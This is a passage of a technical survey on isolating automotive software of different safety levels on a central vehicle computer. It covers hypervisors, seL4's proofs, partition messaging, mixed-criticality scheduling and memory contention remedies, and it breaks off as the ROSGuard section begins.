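Jailhouse uses Linux to start the machine, load the hypervisor and launch the other partitions. Martins and Pinto therefore consider that Linux system arguably part of the code on which every partition depends, and it is far larger than the hypervisor. Jailhouse looks almost as simple as Bao only if the count is limited to the hypervisor's core. The seL4 kernel and one monitor total about 55,000 lines, not far below Xen, but a fault in one guest's monitor should not reach another guest.

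Certification requires more than a small code base. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), which examines Jailhouse against ISO 26262, says a small code base makes certification easier "(theoretically)". Martins and Pinto found that none of the four projects supplied the other material an assessor would expect, such as a requirements specification, although Xen had begun to prepare it. Commercial suppliers were ahead. Lucas and colleagues list Green Hills' INTEGRITY Multivisor as certified to ASIL D.

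### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4's developers have produced a computer-checked mathematical proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some processors, they have also proved that the compiled program matches the C code. Further proofs show that one program cannot change another's data without permission (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or learn its secrets (confidentiality). These results hold only if engineers configure the system correctly, for example by not giving two isolated programs write access to each other's memory.

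The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since it completed the first proof in 2009. Developers did find defects in code outside the proofs, including the multicore version and the code that starts the kernel. This contrast is good evidence that the proofs work, but it also shows how much depends on what they leave out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main assumptions:

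- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, with no faulty circuits or randomly flipped bits.
- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, as is the handling of caches and of stored address conversions.
- Devices that access memory directly are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality, information leaks only through channels in the model, which excludes timing.

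The assumption about devices is the hardest to meet in a central computer, because its GPU and other accelerators write to memory directly. An IOMMU could limit their access, but in May 2026 seL4's *Verified Configurations* listed no verified version that took one into account. The project's alternative is to formally verify the driver of each such device. That may be feasible for a simple network adapter, but a GPU driver is probably far too large.

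Central computers also tend to use several 64-bit Arm cores and run guest operating systems. The 64-bit Arm version of seL4 had a proof of functional correctness, but its integrity proof was unfinished, and no version that supports guest systems had a completed integrity proof. In 2024, seL4 developers still listed a verified multicore design among their plans. A carmaker could cite the proofs as strong evidence about the kernel's code, but would need separate evidence for the multicore parts, the IOMMU settings and the chip.

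### Messages between partitions

A brake program cannot be completely isolated, because it needs data from other software, such as a request to slow down from the driver-assistance software. The kernel can copy each message from the sender's memory into the receiver's. A shared buffer is faster, and the MMU tables can ensure that the sender can write to it but the receiver can only read it. Mauser and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, one-way data containers, in their review of vehicle software architectures. With such a container, the entertainment software can read the car's speed but cannot write anything back.

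Rushby recommends a separate buffer for each pair of partitions, because two senders sharing a buffer could overwrite each other's messages. The sender can still change the buffer while the receiver is reading it, so the receiver should copy the message before checking it.

AUTOSAR specifies checks for messages between control units, which also work between partitions on one chip. The sender adds three items to each message:

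- A data ID states which message it is, for example the speed of the front left wheel.
- A counter goes up by one with every message. An eight-bit counter restarts at 0 after 255.
- A checksum is a number calculated from the data, the ID and the counter.

The receiver recalculates the checksum, compares it with the one in the message and checks the other two items. If the counter stops changing for too long, the receiver treats the connection as lost. These checks suit communication up to ASIL D. Because they run at the two ends, they can also detect faults in the software and hardware that carry the message. However, they need messages sent at regular intervals, because without an expected arrival time the receiver may not detect that a message is missing.

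Suppose a partition reports the car's speed every 10 milliseconds and the car is travelling at 90 km/h. The last message had a counter value of 41, and the receiver tolerates one lost message.

| What arrives next | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counter 42, correct checksum, 90 km/h | Normal operation | Accepted |
| Counter 42, wrong checksum | A bit changed on the way | Rejected |
| Counter 41 again | An old message came twice | Recognized as a repeat |
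| Counter 46 | Four messages are missing | Error |
| Data ID of another message | The message went to the wrong receiver | Rejected |
| No new message for too long | The sender or channel has stopped | Timeout |
| Counter 42, correct checksum, 30 km/h | The sender calculated the wrong speed | Accepted |

The false speed passes the check because the sender calculates the checksum after calculating the speed. A correct checksum shows only that the number 30 arrived as sent, so the car may not be travelling at 30 km/h.

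An old measurement can pass in the same way if the sender puts it in a new message with a new counter value. Rushby describes a remedy by Kopetz in which the sender states how long each value stays accurate enough to use. For example, if engine oil temperature changes by at most 1% of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, a perfectly accurate reading is usable for half a second. The receiver can then discard expired values, but it still relies on the sender for both the value and the expiry time.

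### An accepted wrong value

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes an accident of this type. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply flight measurements to other systems, began to send intermittent wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers pitched the nose down in response to false readings of the angle at which air met the wings. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

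According to Flight Safety Australia's *beast in the machine* (2025), the unit's processor had packaged and labelled data incorrectly. Its built-in tests missed the problem, so the unit sent the readings as valid. A message ID would not necessarily protect against such a fault, because a sender can attach a valid ID to the wrong number.

The flight-control computers had an algorithm for detecting and managing incorrect data. However, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists as a finding that the manufacturer's early-1990s safety assessment did not fully consider frequent spikes from one of these units.

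The sensor unit and the flight-control computers were separate machines, so partitions that met Rushby's Gold Standard would not have prevented the accident. A central car computer that isolates its functions as well as separate control units do would have the same weakness. The receiver has to check values against other sensors or physical limits, and engineers have to anticipate the pattern of errors that the check must catch.

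### What the research literature recommends

Mauser and colleagues searched the Scopus database for research on central vehicle computers that run software of different safety levels. They found 97 studies and included 21, all of them peer-reviewed and published between 2010 and 2024. Their recommendations cover five layers:

- **Hardware.** Put software of similar criticality on the same core or section of the chip. Private memory and caches make timing more predictable, but a fixed allocation of cores gives up some performance.
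- **Hypervisor.** Use a type 1 hypervisor, which runs directly on the hardware. A type 2 hypervisor runs on a host operating system, so a crash of the host can stop every partition.
- **Operating systems.** Run time-critical control under a real-time operating system, and demanding tasks such as object detection under Linux.
- **Middleware.** In the software that carries data between programs, use one-way containers, access controls, checksums and redundant copies of important data. Watchdogs should monitor whether programs run on time.
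- **Applications.** Build programs from loosely connected parts that developers can update separately. Containers help with this, but they should run on top of a hypervisor.

The advice on containers is consistent with the code comparison. A carmaker could use containers to update apps within the entertainment partition and rely on the hypervisor to protect the brakes from a fault in the Linux kernel that those apps share.

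Mauser and colleagues reviewed what researchers have proposed but did not test the combined design. They repeat a claim from the literature that virtualization guarantees isolation in space and time. The MMU and IOMMU tables give good support for isolation in space, but Martins and Pinto measured partitions slowing each other down, which is a failure of isolation in time, on all four of their systems.

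The selection of studies also has gaps. Mauser and colleagues did not follow citations from one paper to another, and they had to leave out some relevant work, including Chinese-language papers, although several of the most integrated cars on sale come from China. They found little public data from manufacturers to check recent designs against, and they leave open how well practices from integrated modular avionics would transfer to cars.

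## Sharing processor time between functions of different importance

Even with its memory protected, the brake program can miss a deadline if a video player is using the processor when the brake program needs it. The simplest protection is to give each function its own core, as static-partitioning hypervisors do. But a central computer runs many more functions than it has cores, so some functions have to take turns on the same core.

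Engineers describe this work as a set of tasks that the computer repeats. Each repetition is called a job. A task's period is the time between the starts of consecutive jobs, and a job's deadline is the time by which it must finish. To show that every job meets its deadline, engineers need each task's worst-case execution time, the longest time one of its jobs can take on the given hardware. They rarely know it exactly, so they use an estimate, called a budget.

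Suppose that two tasks share one core:

- Task A prepares the next stretch of sound for the loudspeakers. It has low criticality, runs every 10 ms and has a budget of 4 ms.
- Task B decides whether the car must brake for an obstacle. It is critical and runs every 25 ms. In tests it never took more than 7 ms, but a cautious analysis allows for 15 ms.

Each job must finish before the next job of the same task is due. The tasks do not wait for each other's data or devices, and switching between them takes no time.

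### Fixed time windows

ARINC 653 gives each partition on an aircraft computer windows of processor time that repeat in a fixed cycle. *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015) explains that the partition's tasks compete by priority within a window. If a program gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own partition's windows.

If A and B each had a partition, this cycle of 50 ms would suit them:

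| Task | Windows (ms from the start of the cycle) |
|---|---|
| A | 0–4, 10–14, 23–27, 30–34, 40–44 |
| B | 4–10, 14–23, 27–30, 34–40, 44–50 |

B gets its full 15 ms before each of its deadlines, at 25 and 50 ms, and A gets 4 ms in every 10. The windows fill the whole cycle, so the core has no room for a third task. But if B takes only 7 ms per job, as it did in the tests, the core is idle for 16 of every 50 ms.

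Real systems show similar gaps. In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, Vestal (2007) found that the budgets in three aircraft systems were on average 21.4%, 71.5% and 33.9% higher than the longest times engineers had measured. In the third system, the budgets added up to 93.1% of the processor's time and the longest measured times to 58.9%. With strictly fixed windows, that system would have left about a third of the processor's time unused even when every task took its longest measured time.

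The gap comes from how engineers estimate execution times. *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (Graydon and Bate) compares the main methods. The simplest is to run many tests and take the longest time observed, but this can be too low because no set of tests covers every case. Static analysis examines every path through the code using a model of the processor. If the model and the inputs are correct, the result is never too low, but it can be far too high. Some analyses have come within 20% of the longest observed time, while complex processor features such as several levels of cache can lead to overestimates of 100% or more.

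### Vestal's model

Steve Vestal, an engineer at Honeywell, suggested using both kinds of estimate. He conjectured that engineers tend to give a task a larger budget when they need to be more certain that the task will stay within it. In his model, a task can therefore have several budgets, one for each level of assurance. Most later work uses two, an ordinary budget C(LO) and a cautious one C(HI). For task B, these are 7 and 15 ms.

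Vestal applied the model to fixed-priority scheduling, in which the core always runs the waiting task with the highest priority and interrupts any other. A task's worst-case response time R, from the moment a job is due to the moment it finishes, is the smallest solution of

R = C + Σ ⌈R / T_j⌉ · C_j

C is the task's own budget. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which has period T_j and budget C_j. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so ⌈R / T_j⌉ is the number of times task j can interrupt before the job finishes. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with R = C and recalculate until the result stops changing or passes the deadline.

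Vestal instead chose every budget in the equation to suit the task being checked. To check the sound task, A, engineers can use B's ordinary budget, since an occasional gap in the music is tolerable. To check B, they use its cautious budget. They also need a limit on A's running time that is reliable enough for a braking function, although nobody has developed the sound software to that standard. The operating system can enforce this limit by stopping any job of A that reaches 4 ms.

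With two tasks, there are only two possible orders of priority:

- **B first.** Task A has to wait for B, so it finishes after 4 + 7 = 11 ms and misses its deadline of 10 ms.
- **A first.** With B's ordinary budget, the calculation goes from 7 to 11 to 15 ms and stays there, so B finishes in time. With the cautious budget, it goes from 15 to 23 to 27 ms, and B misses its deadline of 25 ms.

When neither order works, as here, Vestal's remedy was an older technique called period transformation, which cuts a long critical task into slices. The scheduler could run B for 3 ms in every 5 ms, ahead of A. B would then have its 15 ms of processor time after 23 ms, and A would finish exactly at its 10 ms deadline. In practice, though, every switch between tasks takes time, and even a microsecond would make A late. In *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review of the research since Vestal's paper, Burns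 and Davis (2022) also point out that a task may hold a lock on shared data between slices and keep other tasks waiting.

Vestal tested his methods on the three aircraft systems by calculating how much every execution time could grow before a task missed its deadline. Choosing the budgets by criticality raised this limit by 11%, 2% and 2% over the traditional method. Adding period transformation brought the gains to 11%, 42% and 59%. He called the results suggestive but not conclusive, because Honeywell had not collected the data for this purpose and he had to guess some of the budgets.

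### Adaptive mixed criticality

B misses its deadline with A first because A interrupts it a third time, at 20 ms. By then, B has already used more than its ordinary budget, so the computer could have known that something unusual was happening. In 2011, Baruah, Burns and Davis, in *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*, proposed a scheme that acts on this information, adaptive mixed criticality (AMC):

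1. The system starts in normal mode, in which all tasks run by priority.
2. The operating system measures how long each job has been running.
3. If a critical job uses up its ordinary budget without finishing, the system enters a high-criticality mode and stops running low-criticality tasks.
4. The system can return to normal mode later, for example when the core has nothing left to do.

The worst-case response time of a critical task then has three parts:

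R(HI) = C(HI) + Σ ⌈R(HI) / T_j⌉ · C_j(HI) + Σ ⌈R(LO) / T_k⌉ · C_k

The first sum covers the higher-priority critical tasks j, which may all need their cautious budgets. The second covers the higher-priority low-criticality tasks k, which can interrupt only until the mode changes. It contains R(LO), the analyzed task's response time in normal mode, as the latest time this can happen. If every task stays within its ordinary budget, the job finishes by R(LO), so any mode change that affects it must come earlier.

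For task B, R(LO) is 15 ms and there are no other critical tasks, so

R(HI) = 15 + ⌈15 / 10⌉ · 4 = 15 + 8 = 23 ms.

In the worst case, A runs from 0 to 4 ms and from 10 to 14 ms, and B runs the rest of the time. At 15 ms, B has used 7 ms. If B has not finished, the scheduler drops A's next job, and B runs without interruption until 23 ms.

| Arrangement | A finishes by | B finishes by, if it needs 7 ms | B finishes by, if it needs 15 ms |
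|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 11 ms (late) | 7 ms | 15 ms |
| A first, A always runs | 4 ms | 15 ms | 27 ms (late) |
| A first, AMC | 4 ms | 15 ms | 23 ms, with A dropped after 15 ms |

AMC also lets tasks use the idle time in the fixed windows. Suppose the carmaker adds a low-criticality map task with a period of 50 ms, a budget of 12 ms and the lowest priority. In normal mode, the map task finishes within 46 ms. Because it has the lowest priority, it cannot delay B, which still finishes within 23 ms. If every task had a cautious budget, the three tasks would need 124% of the core.

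Baruah and colleagues present the two budgets as a way to satisfy both the system's designer, who is confident in the shorter time, and the certification authority, which insists on the longer one. All tasks meet their deadlines if the designer is right, and the critical ones still do if the authority is right.

The original rules can drop work unnecessarily. Suppose that A takes only 2 ms per job. B then starts at 2 ms and uses up its 7 ms at 9 ms, so the scheduler drops A, although B is well ahead of its worst case. *Analysis-Runtime Co-design for Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling* (Bate, Burns and Davis, 2022) changes the condition for dropping work. The system keeps running everything until a critical job has failed to finish by R(LO), here 15 ms, counted from when the core became busy with that task or more urgent ones. In this example, B could take up to 11 ms without the scheduler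 dropping any of A's jobs.

The equations above still guarantee the critical deadlines under the new rule. In simulations of 500 task sets with periods typical of cars and aircraft, the new rule cut the number of low-criticality jobs dropped or finished late to 2.5% of the number under the original rules. Bate and colleagues report that aircraft makers, who prefer simple scheduling methods, are adopting AMC.

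### Scheduling by deadline

Fixed priorities are not the only option. Under earliest deadline first (EDF), the core always runs the job whose deadline comes next, so the order can change from moment to moment. EDF can schedule independent tasks on one core, with deadlines equal to their periods, as long as their total utilization is at most 1. Utilization is budget divided by period. For A and B, with B's cautious budget, it is

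4/10 + 15/25 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

EDF would therefore just fit both tasks without ever dropping A. The windows in the 50 ms table are an EDF schedule worked out in advance. But EDF would have no processor time left for switching between tasks, and it could not guarantee all the deadlines if the carmaker added the map task.

EDF with virtual deadlines (EDF-VD) combines this method with Vestal's two budgets. In normal mode, the scheduler gives critical tasks earlier deadlines than their real ones so that they run sooner. If one of them exceeds its ordinary budget, the scheduler drops the low-criticality tasks and goes back to the real deadlines.

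For example, suppose the cautious analysis had given B 18 ms instead of 15. The total utilization would be 1.12, too much for EDF. Under AMC, B would finish at 26 ms, one millisecond late. Under EDF-VD, engineers could give B a virtual deadline of 12 ms. If both tasks start together, A runs until 4 ms, and then B starts. A's next job arrives at 10 ms with a deadline of 20 ms, but B's virtual deadline is earlier, so B keeps running and uses up its ordinary budget at 11 ms. If B needs more time, the scheduler drops A, and B finishes by 22 ms.

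Earliest-deadline-first (EDF) scheduling is at least as good as fixed-priority scheduling for ordinary task sets on one core, but Burns and Davis note that this is no longer true when tasks have different criticality levels. EDF with virtual deadlines (EDF-VD) shortens the deadlines of all critical tasks by the same factor, which makes it easy to analyse. Later methods choose a separate factor for each task.

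### When dropped tasks matter

Most of these schemes protect critical tasks by sacrificing others, and engineers who build safety-critical systems have objected to this. The sound task, for example, might also play the chime that warns the driver to brake. Graydon and Bate doubt that any task is so unimportant that it need never run again after a brief overload, though some versions of the model imply this. Developers told them in confidence that some high-integrity functions depend on data from low-integrity ones. The receiving function can cope with missing data only for a while, so the system has to restart the sender.

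Researchers have responded with many forms of degraded service. According to Burns and Davis, a system can finish jobs that have already started, lower the priority of less critical tasks, run them less often or let them miss an occasional deadline. It can also shorten their computation, move them to another processor or drop them in a planned order. In the example, the sound task could switch to a version without surround effects that needs only 2 ms. B would then finish by 15 + 8 + 2 = 25 ms, which is its deadline, and the chime would still sound. Degraded service therefore uses some of the time that dropping A would have saved.

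Deciding which tasks to drop is a harder problem. Scheduling papers often treat a task's integrity level as a measure of its importance, but an ASIL reflects more than the severity of a failure. Esper and colleagues compare two functions whose failures are equally severe and equally hard to control. If one failure can cause harm only in a rare driving situation and the other in a common one, the first function may be rated ASIL A and the second ASIL D. When the rare situation does occur, losing the ASIL A function can be just as deadly.

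ASIL decomposition creates another problem, because the scheduler might drop one of the two lower-level programs that together meet an ASIL D requirement. Burns and Davis warn that this would remove the diversity on which the safety argument depends. One remedy is to give each task a separate importance rating, which the scheduler uses to decide what to drop first, and to use the integrity level only for verification. Graydon and Bate recommend this separation, and Burns and Davis describe scheduling methods that use it. A task's importance can also change with circumstances. For example, the parking camera matters more in reverse than on a motorway.

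### Conflicts with the safety standards

Esper and colleagues checked the model against ISO 26262 and two related standards for industrial equipment and aircraft software. All three require isolation in time between functions of different safety levels. But under AMC, the response time of a critical task depends on the scheduler successfully stopping less critical ones. Esper and colleagues see a high risk that a certification authority would consider this insufficient isolation. They recommend suspending only tasks that have no safety requirement.

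The standards also do not tell engineers to estimate execution time differently at each level. They call for more rigorous testing at higher levels, which does not necessarily produce a longer estimate. Graydon and Bate describe two analysis tools, one of which gives a shorter time but has better evidence that it works correctly. Engineers would then have more confidence in the smaller budget, contrary to Vestal's conjecture. This does little harm because they can use the shorter estimate for both budgets, but they gain nothing from having two budgets.

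Burns and Davis reply that the model has two separate uses. The first is to verify that critical tasks meet their deadlines even under the cautious assumptions. In a system with very high integrity, no job should ever exceed its ordinary budget, so the mode change is mainly theoretical. The second use is to keep as much as possible running when something goes wrong, and for this designers can choose any form of degraded service. This reply is more convincing for aircraft than for cars, because Burns and Davis expect that cars may experience real mode changes.

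Burns and Davis (2026) also acknowledge in the 14th and final edition of their review, *Mixed Criticality Systems*, that extensive research has not resolved the field's main conflict. Certified systems need complete separation, or at least partitions that never change, while efficient scheduling needs partitions that can give up processor time to each other.

A carmaker could avoid most of these objections by letting AMC drop only QM tasks, such as music and maps, and keeping functions with an ASIL in fixed time windows or on separate cores. Some processor time would still go unused, but the carmaker would not have to explain in its safety case why the computer switched off a safety function.

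### Time-triggered planning

ISO 26262 does not prescribe a scheduling method. Esper and colleagues report that it lists several mechanisms against timing faults, including fixed priorities, monitoring of execution times, and cyclic or time-triggered scheduling. In a time-triggered system, a clock starts each task at a time that engineers chose in advance. The 50 ms table is a small example of such a schedule for one core. One schedule can also cover several cores and computers, and the messages between them, if all their clocks are synchronized.

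A shared plan is especially useful when a function involves several computers. Suppose B sends its brake command to a zone controller, which checks for commands every 10 ms. If the two computers are not synchronized, a command may arrive just after a check and wait almost 10 ms. At 90 km/h, the car travels 25 cm in that time. With a shared plan, engineers know that B finishes by 23 and 50 ms in each cycle. If a message takes 1 ms, they can have the zone controller check at 24 and 51 ms, which removes most of the wait.

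Such plans are easy to inspect, because every task has a known time slot and any departure from it is a fault. They are also rigid. The response to an unexpected event has to wait for the next suitable window, and programmers may have to cut long functions into pieces that fit. An over-the-air update that lengthens one task can force engineers to recalculate the whole plan. Fixed plans therefore suit AUTOSAR's Classic Platform better than the Adaptive Platform that central computers need.

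Time-triggered plans also have to reserve the cautious budgets unless engineers prepare more than one plan. Burns and Davis describe research in which the computer stores a separate table for each criticality level. In the example, the normal table could give B 7 ms per job and leave the rest for sound and maps. If B overran, the computer would switch to one that gave B its full 15 ms.

Fu Shen, chief system architect at the software company TrustMotion, argues that predictable timing is the central problem of the new vehicle computers. He said at an industry forum in September 2026 that centralization makes timing harder for two reasons, according to Gasgoo's *TrustMotion's Fu Shen* (2026). Moving control logic away from the brakes and motors lengthens the path to them, which makes it difficult to respond within milliseconds. A single platform may also run hundreds or thousands of applications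 with different safety levels that compete for the same resources. In his view, no single chip or operating system can solve this.

He recommends that engineers specify delays, resource needs and complete paths from sensor to actuator during design. They can then check early whether the architecture is adequate, instead of adjusting individual tasks late in development.

Fu Shen has a commercial interest in this conclusion because TrustMotion, which was called TTTech Auto until April 2026 and belongs to the chipmaker NXP, sells MotionWise, a platform that plans and schedules tasks in this way. Gasgoo's report includes no measurements of how well MotionWise works. But his description of the problem has independent support. The first open issue Burns and Davis list is the need for an analysis that covers networks and memory as well as the processor. His remedy is also consistent with the standards,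 which already accept time-triggered scheduling.

Any such plan depends on the execution times engineers put into it. The calculations for A and B assumed that a job takes no longer when other cores are busy, which is often false on a chip with shared caches and memory. B's running time may vary even more if it uses a neural network on a shared GPU for braking decisions.

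## Contention for caches and memory

On most chips, all cores share a cache, an interconnect and memory chips, so a core that uses them heavily slows the others. In the scheduling example, the longest measured time for task B, the obstacle check, was 7 ms. If engineers measured it while the other cores were idle, a slowdown by a factor of 2.2 would raise that time to 15.4 ms, above the task's cautious budget of 15 ms.

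### The path of one memory request

Suppose the brake program and the video player run on different cores, each in its own partition, and the brake program reads a wheel speed:

1. The core first looks in its private cache, which no other core can use. If the wheel speed is there, the read takes a few clock cycles and nothing can delay it.
2. If not, the request goes to the shared cache. The video player may have filled this cache with picture data and evicted the wheel speed, meaning that its data took the place of the older entry.
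3. The shared cache then has to fetch the wheel speed from memory. It notes the request in a miss register and makes room by removing an old entry. If a program has changed that entry, the cache holds it in a writeback buffer until it can be written to memory. When the miss registers or the buffer are full, the cache stops accepting requests from every core, even for data it already holds.
4. The request crosses the interconnect, which also carries traffic from the GPU, video decoder and network adapter. It may have to wait behind a long transfer.
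5. At the memory controller, the request joins a queue. Many controllers reorder the queue to move more data per second, so later requests from the video player can overtake it.

The MMU permits all of this traffic because neither program touches the other's data.

### Slowdowns of more than 300 times

Bechtel and Yun (2019) showed in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* how severe step 3 can be. They considered a malicious app downloaded to a car's computer and restricted to its own core and memory. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer with four Arm Cortex-A53 cores, one core ran a test program whose data fitted in the shared cache, while the other three repeatedly overwrote arrays too large for that cache. The test program took up to 346 times as long as it did when run alone.

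When Bechtel and Yun gave each core its own part of the cache, the test program's cache miss rate fell from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the program remained about as slow, so eviction was not the main cause of the slowdown. Programs that only read memory had little effect on these cores. In a simulation with enough miss registers for every request, a larger writeback buffer reduced the delay, which suggests that this buffer was the bottleneck.

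More realistic programs slowed down less. Image-processing benchmarks took up to 81 times as long on the Raspberry Pi, while smaller benchmarks, whose data mostly fitted in the private cache, took up to 5.4 times as long. A compact brake controller is probably more like the smaller benchmarks, and camera-based obstacle detection is probably more like the image-processing ones. Both figures are well above 2.2. However, they were measured on hobbyist boards running programs written to cause as much interference as possible, so they do not predict how much a video player would slow other programs in a car. Results also varied by processor. The older Cortex-A7 showed no significant slowdown in the test that produced the factor of 346.

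### Delay from the protection hardware

The IOMMU, which stops devices from writing to the wrong partition's memory, can also cause delays. It looks up each address in tables in main memory and keeps recent results in a small cache. If several devices share that cache, they can evict each other's results.

Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, measured this on a Xilinx ZCU104 board. One device made 16-byte transfers while a program on the processor drove eight other transfer channels through the same IOMMU. The nearest cache held only 64 address translations, too few for both. With the device running at 100 MHz, the average times per transfer were:

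| | IOMMU off | IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|
| Device alone | 186 ns | 185 ns |
| With competing transfers | 195 ns | 272–274 ns |

The IOMMU barely slowed transfers until other devices competed for it. Transfers then took 1.47 times as long on average. In the worst case, with the device running at 300 MHz, the longest transfer took 1.79 times as long.

The extra delay was about 100 ns per transfer, regardless of size. It cut the device's throughput by about a third for 16-byte transfers and about 10% for 1-kilobyte transfers, and had almost no effect at 4 kilobytes. It would barely affect a video decoder that moves whole frames. A function that waits for 1,000 small transfers in a row would lose about 0.1 ms. Task B could tolerate that, but it is significant for a control loop that has to respond within a fraction of a millisecond. Costa and colleagues suggest giving critical devices priority,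 or placing their data so that their translations do not compete with those of other devices, but did not test either.

### Dividing the cache

Engineers can prevent eviction by dividing the shared cache. A cache works like a table in which the memory address determines the row, called a set, and the data can go into any column, called a way. Way partitioning reserves columns for particular cores and needs hardware support. In set partitioning, the operating system or hypervisor reserves rows for each partition by giving it only memory pages that map to those rows, a technique called page coloring.

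*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on recent Arm chips. Both usually reduced interference, and neither was consistently better. Way partitioning is easier to set up, but the tested hardware allows at most four partitions per group of cores.

The benefit depended heavily on what the other core was doing. The table shows the longest running times of a program that tracks objects in video, measured on a Rockchip RK3568 chip with way partitioning. Times are given as multiples of the program's running time without interference.

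| Other core | No partitions | Tracker has 1/4 of the cache | Tracker has 1/2 | Tracker has 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads memory | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Writes memory | 1.59 | 2.80 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Partitioning the shared cache slowed the tracker further when the other core wrote continuously. These cores bypass the shared cache during long runs of writes, so the writing program needed little of it. The partition took cache space from the tracker without removing the competition for main memory. When Pradhan and colleagues switched off the bypass in a test with another image-processing program, that program's slowdown fell from 6.1 to 1.72 times. Partitioning can also increase memory traffic, because a program with less cache has to fetch data from main memory more often.

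On Nvidia's Orin chip, partitioning helped less. Orin has three groups of four cores. Each group has its own shared cache, and all three groups share another cache that the researchers could not partition. In one test, the critical program ran slower when it was given a quarter or half of its group's cache than with no partitioning. Running the interfering program in a different group was much more effective. A carmaker could therefore reserve a whole group for the brakes, but some of its cores would be idle.

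### Budgets for memory traffic

Another remedy limits how much data each core may move. MemGuard, a Linux kernel module first published in 2013, gives each core a memory budget for each time period. A hardware counter records the core's cache misses, each of which normally fetches one 64-byte cache line from memory. When the core has used up its budget, the counter triggers an interrupt, and MemGuard keeps the core busy with a task that does not use memory until the next period begins and the core gets a new budget.

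Suppose the memory can deliver 1,000 MB per second even under the least favourable pattern of requests, the figure that Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, use for their test board. With a period of 1 ms, engineers could divide it like this:

| Core | Share | Budget per 1 ms | Cache lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake program | 400 MB/s | 400,000 bytes | 6,250 |
| Video player | 200 MB/s | 200,000 bytes | 3,125 |
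| Two other cores, each | 200 MB/s | 200,000 bytes | 3,125 |

The video player has to read a 1,000,000-byte frame, which would take 1 ms at full speed. With the budget, the player reads for 0.2 ms, waits 0.8 ms and then continues, so it finishes the frame after 4.2 ms. While it waits, the brake program has less competition for memory.

The budget limits average traffic but allows bursts. The player could use up one budget at the end of a period and the next one immediately afterwards, producing 0.4 ms of uninterrupted traffic. A period of 0.1 ms would cut the longest burst to 0.04 ms, but the core would have to handle ten times as many timer interrupts. Earlier research found that a period of 32 µs slowed programs by 79%. Chen and colleagues traced most of this to an old version of MemGuard and a test program running on the core that managed the timer for all the others. With a newer version,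 the slowdown was 9%.

Budgets also reduce the writeback problem if reads and writes have separate limits, which Bechtel and Yun added to MemGuard. Limiting each attacking core to 100 MB of writes per second cut the slowdown on the Raspberry Pi from 345 times to 1.34 times, and a limit of 50 MB per second cut it to 1.2 times. Most ordinary programs write much less than they read, so the limit hardly affected them.

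Bandwidth budgets slow down programs that need a lot of data. In *ETM2*, Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) limited a program that calculates depth from two camera images to between 20% and 40% of the memory bandwidth that their chip could guarantee. On a fast Cortex-A76 core, the program took up to 80 times as long as it did without a limit. This slowdown would be unacceptable for a driver-assistance function that depends on such a program. The experiments also showed that bandwidth budgets do not prevent eviction from the shared cache, so engineers may need to partition the cache as well. The two remedies can work against each other, because a smaller share of the cache causes more misses, which use up the budget sooner.

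MemGuard can lend unused bandwidth to cores that need it, which reduces the waste but does not increase any core's guaranteed bandwidth. Its budgets also apply to whole cores, and *Protecting Memory-Performance Critical Sections in Soft Real-Time Applications* (2015), by MemGuard's developers, points out that a suitable budget is hard to choose for a core that runs several kinds of program. Because MemGuard counts only the CPU cores' cache misses, it does not limit a GPU, which may be the heaviest user of memory on a chip that runs learned models.

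### Controls built into the chip

Hardware can enforce such limits without interrupting the cores. Arm's Memory Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM), an optional part of its processor architecture, labels each memory request with the partition it belongs to, so that caches and memory controllers can apply limits for each label. IRIT (2023), a French computer science institute, lists controls that reserve part of a cache, set minimum and maximum bandwidth, or give some requests priority.

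Arm leaves many details to chipmakers, so two chips with MPAM may offer different controls. Zuepke and colleagues add that Arm did not design MPAM mainly for real-time work. Experience with it is also recent. In December 2025, Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues presented the first practical evaluation on a commercial board, the Radxa Orion O6, in *A First Practical Look at Arm's MPAM for Real-Time Systems*. Linux gained an MPAM driver in the same month, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/drivers/resctrl/mpam_devices.c*. A carmaker that chooses a chip for its MPAM support would therefore have to measure what that chip's controls achieve.

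*A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications* (Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) describes a research chip designed from the start for predictable timing. Its circuits split long transfers into short ones and give each sender a budget. Without these controls, bulk transfers by another device made a critical task's memory delay 225 times as long. The controls reduced the delay by a factor of 44.4, to about five times what it was without interference. When the critical task also had more than half of the shared cache, it reached 75% of its undisturbed speed.

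Private paths to separate memory banks worked better still, letting two accelerators on the chip run at the same time, each as fast as it would alone. That is close to what separate boxes provide, but it requires enough fast on-chip memory for both accelerators. The chip, which has 1 megabyte of this memory and uses 1.2 watts, is far smaller than a central car computer.

### ROSGuard on an Nvidia computer

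Carmakers cannot redesign the chips they buy, and many use Linux for demanding functions. *ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a regulator for such systems that needs only Linux, standard hardware counters and ROS 2, a widely used framework in which programs exchange messages. The researchers tested it on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer with 12 Arm cores.

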